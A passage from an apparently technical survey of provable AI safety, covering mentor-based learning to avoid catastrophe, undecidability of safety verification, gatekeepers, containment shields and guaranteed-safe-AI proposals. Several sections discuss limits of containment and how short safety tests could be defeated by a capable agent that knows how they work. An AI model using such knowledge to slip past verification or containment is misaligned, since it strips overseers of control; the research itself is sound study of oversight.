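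An agent that always asks for help has no regret, but it also never becomes independent. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. Regret here is the *total* extra risk, so this is much stricter than the requirement in ordinary learning problems, where only the *average* loss per step has to approach zero.

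To learn anything about a new input, the agent has to be able to use answers about similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. If each input is a list of $n$ numbers, it requires a constant $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In other words, using the mentor's answer for $x'$ when the input is $x$ changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, suppose the mentor takes the fast action at loads below 0.6 and the careful action above. At a load of 0.61, the fast action is at most $0.01L$ riskier than the careful one.

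### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible inputs, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Local generalization holds because the risk changes gradually. But because the risk returns to zero at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next.

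If the agent asks far fewer than $f$ questions, it has to guess in most sections and is wrong in about half of them. The number of sections must also be much smaller than $T$, because more sections make each wrong action less risky. With one section per step and $L = 1$, even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least about 61% of the time.

If an agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$, the proof sets the number of sections to $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 31,600. The agent has no information about at least 97% of them. A wrong action has an average risk of only about 0.0008%, but the agent takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of surviving all million steps is about 2%. Knowing $L$ and the whole sequence of inputs in advance wouldn't help it.

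### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

In this construction, the mentor's policy can be any combination of safe actions across the sections, and the number of sections grows with $T$. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn.

They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*. For two actions, this is the largest number of inputs on which the class allows every combination of actions. Policies that are fast below some load and careful above it have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them is careful at a low load and fast at a higher one. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as $T$ grows.

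A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are not too concentrated, meaning that the probability of any set of inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Load-threshold policies don't meet it, because an adversary can keep choosing loads between the highest load known to call for the fast action and the lowest known to call for the careful one.

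The algorithm combines two simple rules, both of which depend on a small number $\varepsilon$:

- *Learn which policy the mentor follows.* A standard method called Hedge gives a weight to each of a finite set of candidate policies. The agent proposes an action from a policy drawn at random according to the weights. At random times, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
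- *Ask when the situation is unfamiliar.* The agent looks for a similar earlier input, among those that were unfamiliar at the time, where the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, it asks.

Hedge limits the number of wrong actions to about $T\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second rule limits the extra risk of each one to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. Multiplying these gives a total extra risk of about $LT\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this risk but requires more questions. With $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, and again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

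$$\text{regret} \approx T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}, \qquad \text{questions} \approx T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}.$$

For $n = 1$ and a million steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The agent takes about 100 wrong actions, each adding a risk of at most $0.0001L$, for a total of at most about $0.01L$. It asks about 100,000 questions at random times and up to about 10,000 more when an input is unfamiliar.

As the number of dimensions $n$ rises from 1 to 10, the exponents change from $-1/3$ and $5/6$ to $-1/21$ and $41/42$. The table gives the resulting values for $L = 1$.

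| Dimensions of the input | Steps | Extra risk compared with the mentor | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^6$ | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | $10^6$ | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | $10^{12}$ | 0.27 | 52% |
| 10 | $10^{42}$ | 0.01 | 10% |

The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the theorem is of little practical use with ten dimensions. A particular agent may still do much better than the bound.

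The guarantee applies to a run of $T$ steps, with $\varepsilon$ chosen to suit $T$. For a run of unknown length, the designer can restart the algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the last. If the mentor is perfectly safe, $n = 1$, and the first block of a million steps has a risk of 1%, then the later blocks have risks of about 0.8%, 0.6% and so on. The total stays below about 5% however long the agent runs, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The per-step risks have a small finite sum here because the agent keeps improving, though it never stops asking questions altogether.

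Both assumptions are necessary in some form. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, the task can be impossible even with a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated, because a single wrong action may be fatal. The result also depends on the mentor. If the mentor has a 20% risk of catastrophe, the agent can have the same risk and still have no regret. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, so waiting must be safe.

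### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent with a task to do must do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to MDPs where mistakes can be permanent, nobody resets the agent, and there may be infinitely many states.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. If researchers judge the agent only against the reward it can still attain, it counts as a success even in Hell. Plaut and colleagues instead compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent earns less than the mentor at every later step.

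They prove that an agent can keep both its total loss of reward and its number of questions to about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. For a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 for $n = 1$ and 530,000 for $n = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof uses the earlier model of catastrophe, with a similar algorithm whose total extra risk is about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities, so using the mentor's answer from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. Over the run, these differences add up to no more than the bound on the extra risk, so at any step the agent is about as likely as the mentor to be in a good state. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$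 per step from being in worse states, and multiplying by $T$ gives the formula. The loss from choosing worse actions in those states is no larger.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major unsolved problem. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. They suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

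### Bayesian agents with a mentor

Other researchers have the agent assign a probability to each possible model of the world and update these probabilities as evidence arrives. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent, called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor could from the same situation.

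Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor did. It also outperformed three agents designed to become optimal in every environment, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe in general, because it may be wrong about an action it takes without asking the mentor.

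A pessimistic agent guards against such errors by judging each plan by the worst model it still considers plausible. If the fast action destroys the server in one plausible model, the agent avoids that action or leaves the decision to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine pessimism with a mentor in this way. Plaut and colleagues point out that such work has mostly focused on safety, and that its guarantees about reward don't count losses from earlier mistakes.

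Kosoy (2019) lets the agent take an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually do better than the mentor. For example, a mentor who chooses at random between two safe ways of running a server would let the agent discover which earns more. The method requires a finite number of states and possible models, and its bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. An agent that measures load and temperature precisely may never see the same state twice, so it would have to rely on similarity between states instead.

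## Judging an agent safe before it runs

A developer could also deploy an agent only after proving from its program that it will never enter an unsafe state. This is possible for many programs, but no single test can do it correctly for all of them. This limit follows from Alan Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

### An agent that acts only if a program stops

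Suppose a developer has a test that reads the code of any agent, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the agent will ever delete the customers' backups. To find out whether some program $P$ stops, the developer can build an agent with two instructions:

1. Run $P$ in isolation, where it can't affect the server.
2. Delete the backups.

The agent reaches the second instruction only if $P$ stops, so the test would report that the agent is unsafe if $P$ stops and safe if $P$ runs forever. The test would therefore solve Turing's halting problem for every program. No test can do this. If one could, someone could write a program that applied the test to its own code and then did the opposite of what the test predicted.

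In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use this construction to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. A containment strategy, as they define it, stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm to people and lets it run otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program and has at least one operation that harms people, so predicting harm would require solving the halting problem. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of an agent and an environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever breaking the rules about deferring to humans.

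### Evidence for "unsafe" but not for "safe"

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who decides which programs an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Certificates can be arbitrarily long, and the gatekeeper can search for them indefinitely.

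For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", the rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete. The certificate is the number of steps a program takes to break the rule, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. The rulebook of permitted programs can't be both complete and correct. If every safe program had a certificate of safety and no unsafe program did, the gatekeeper could take the agent that deletes the backups when $P$ stops and search for both kinds of certificate at once. It would eventually find one and learn whether $P$ stops, which no program can determine for every $P$.

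Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody had proved by November 2026. There is no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so running the program for any practical length of time would not show whether it is safe. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program, but infinitely many other safe programs would still have no certificate.

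For any correct rulebook, Pérez-Acle can even construct a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain that certificate, because the program would find it and become unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program stays safe. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) compares how much a formal system can describe with how much information a single case contains, and derives a related limit that more computing power does not remove.

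Some other rules allow no complete rulebook for confirming either compliance or violation. One example is "eventually answer every request". A finite record cannot confirm compliance, because the next request may go unanswered, or a violation, because a late answer may still come.

This difference between the two verdicts shows an error in Nayebi's paper. Logicians rank undecidable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy, where statements of the form "there is a step at which..." are on the $\Sigma$ side and statements of the form "at every step..." are on the $\Pi$ side. Nayebi places the agents that can misbehave on the $\Pi$ side, but the proof gives that form for the agents that *never* misbehave. Agents that can misbehave belong on the $\Sigma$ side, which agrees with Pérez-Acle's classification of unsafe programs. The problem is undecidable either way, but Nayebi's classification would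 wrongly suggest that finite evidence can confirm that an agent is safe and cannot confirm a violation.

Nayebi also concludes that no oversight method at any finite level of this hierarchy can certify permanent safety. But that theorem is about agents that can consult the same oracle as the overseer. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers undecidable questions. An overseer with an oracle for the halting problem could correctly judge every ordinary program, meaning one that has no oracle.

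### What a time limit costs

If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can run it for $T$ steps in a sandbox and check whether it performs the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no test that is always correct can be much faster in the worst case. Someone can write a program that runs the test on its own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing otherwise. If the test finishes early enough for the program to act within its $T$ steps, the verdict is wrong. On a standard model of a computer, an always-correct test must therefore take a number of steps roughly proportional to $T$ in the worst case.

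Real computers have finite memory, which makes safety decidable in principle. A program with $m$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^m$ configurations. If it runs for $2^m$ steps without entering an unsafe state, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will never enter an unsafe state. But a test that is always correct may need a number of steps proportional to $2^m$. With only 100 bits of memory, $2^{100}$ steps at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

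The fast algorithms for computing a viability kernel don't avoid this difficulty. They require a model with every transition written out, and a short program can describe a model with far too many states to list.

### Approving only some of the safe programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise every safe program. Let $S$ be the set of safe programs and $O$ the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper then needs a set $A$ of admitted programs with

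$$O \subseteq A \subseteq S.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement if and only if some such $A$ has a membership test that always finishes. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough for some such $A$ to have a procedure that eventually confirms every member and never confirms anything else. For the proof, a gatekeeper given a suitable $A$ admits its members. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a suitable $A$.

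For example, if a company only needs programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their code and reject everything else. Linux uses the same principle for eBPF programs, which extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. A verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects any it cannot prove safe. In another approach, proof-carrying code, the program's author must supply the proof.

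In keeping out unsafe programs, the gatekeeper also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible small model of a certain type. The rule "admit a model if it contains no forbidden operation" never admitted an unsafe model. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### Random programs and hostile ones

The proofs use programs designed to defeat the test. To see how often ordinary programs are unsafe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, with 4 to 24 instructions each, and ran them for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those did something unsafe almost immediately. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length.

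These results may be too favourable. Pérez-Acle excluded programs that the reference methods couldn't classify, which were probably among the hardest. The programs also contained no constant above 7, and a simple countdown from 7 delays the forbidden operation only until step 17.

Pérez-Acle also wrote a program against each of eight gatekeepers and tested them at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program written against it for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran programs for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

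Short tests can therefore work well on programs that nobody designed to pass them. That is little evidence that they would work on code written by a capable agent that knows how the tests work and would benefit from defeating them.

### What a developer can still prove

These theorems all concern a single test for a whole class of programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. A particular agent can be easy to judge. If the server agent's code can issue only the careful action, and that action never causes a failure, the proof of safety takes one line. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which repeats the halting argument, likewise notes that different specifications apply to tests that may abstain, to restricted classes of systems and to controllers that change an agent's behaviour.

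Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted classes don't help with superintelligence, because its programmers would use a language that can express any program and would give it the state of the world as input. But it is still possible to prove things about a particular program written in such a language. Even an agent that runs arbitrary programs can be provably safe if a shield controls its actions. If the shield blocks every command to delete the backups, the backups are safe whether or not $P$ stops. The impossibility comes from also requiring containment to let every harmless program run.

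*Containment Verification* (2026) puts this idea into practice. It treats the AI as a black box that may output any action of the permitted type, and gives a computer-checked proof that the software between the AI and the outside world still respects a safety specification. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the AI itself. The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through that software, and it doesn't cover whether the AI's permitted messages are true.

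An agent that rewrites itself is harder to certify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that a developer can verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no general procedure can certify that the system will stay safe after each later modification. A developer can avoid this limit by accepting only modifications that come with a proof of safety, like the gate Scrivens studied. The system can then keep changing and stay safe, but the developer will have to reject some harmless improvements.

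### Can sampling show that a risk is zero?

Nayebi proposes checking only a finite number of steps, $H$. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, there are finitely many runs to examine, so the question is decidable. Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can also efficiently decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The algorithm simulates the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

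This algorithm can't distinguish a zero probability of misbehavior from a small one. Given enough runs, it would almost certainly classify an agent that misbehaves 10% of the time as safe. Removing the noise and rejecting any agent with a single violation would help, but an agent with a one-in-a-million risk per run would still have a 99% chance of passing 10,000 runs.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that an efficient method for checking whether any given policy is safe is unlikely to exist. Take a logical formula with $m$ yes/no variables and a policy that misbehaves exactly when its input makes the formula false. If we set each variable by a fair coin toss, the risk is zero exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. With 100 variables and a single combination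 that makes the formula false, the risk is $2^{-100}$, too small for any feasible number of simulations to reveal.

Sampling can still put an upper limit on the risk of a violation. If $N$ independent simulated runs contain no violation, a developer can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below about $3/N$, provided the simulation matches the real environment. After 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.1%. But even with a risk that small, the chance of at least one violation grows over a long deployment.

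### The claim that safe AI is impossible

Yao goes much further than this construction and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao's argument about logical formulas is sound, but it concerns the policies that are hardest to verify. Yao replies that the worst case matters because capable systems search for edge cases. That is a good reason to require safety on every input, but the developer can still reject any policy that is too hard to verify.

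Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters and calls a network safe if its margin is at least $\epsilon$. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below $\epsilon$. This is true only if the margin is exactly $\epsilon$. If the margin is $2\epsilon$, continuity ensures that all sufficiently small changes leave it above $\epsilon$, so the safe settings around that network fill a region of positive volume. In Yao's sample of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold, whereas almost certainly none would have if the safe settings had measure zero.

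Two related results assume most of what they conclude. The first is that training will almost surely miss the safe policies, but this relies on an axiom that these policies form an extremely thin set. The second is that safe policies are a vanishing fraction of all policies, but this relies on the assumption that exactly one policy is safe. Without that assumption, the fraction can be large. If an agent has two actions in each of ten states and must avoid one action in just one of those states, half of all policies that fix one action per state are safe. Even if safe policies were rare, a developer could still build one deliberately.

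Yao's central argument is that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, yet can only teach a rule through examples if they already know it completely. The second claim is false, because a mentor can recognise the right action in each situation without being able to state a general rule, and an agent can generalise from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent that learns this way has a risk close to the mentor's if the mentor's policy is simple enough and similar situations call for similar actions. Whether real safety rules meet those conditions is an empirical question.

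### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for building AI that developers can verify comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They combine three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

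For the server agent, the world model is the MDP, the specification is "never enter Failed", and the verifier checks that the agent's policy always keeps it inside the viability kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to systems such as self-driving cars, household robots and medical advisers.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read. For parts of the world that nobody can predict, such as human behaviour, the paper suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Shields treat the wind around a drone in the same way. With either method, a set that is too large may leave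 no safe action.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that is proved safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This is the same formula as for accumulating risk, so long runs need extremely accurate models. Someone also has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

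They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to account for any event that could affect safety. The agent's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can inspect. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

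The specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure would miss some of the harm, just as an incomplete reward does. They therefore recommend starting with narrower requirements, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

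Writing the proofs was also a major obstacle in 2024, since proving even simple properties of software took specialists a great deal of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of that work. AI systems have since become far better at producing proofs that a computer can check, so the world model and the specification are now more likely to be the bottlenecks.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports more research on these methods but concludes that they can't yet provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their environment together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error in some such learned models. But as *Towards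 Responsible AI* points out, a formal guarantee holds only in the model, so its practical value depends on how well the model describes the real world.
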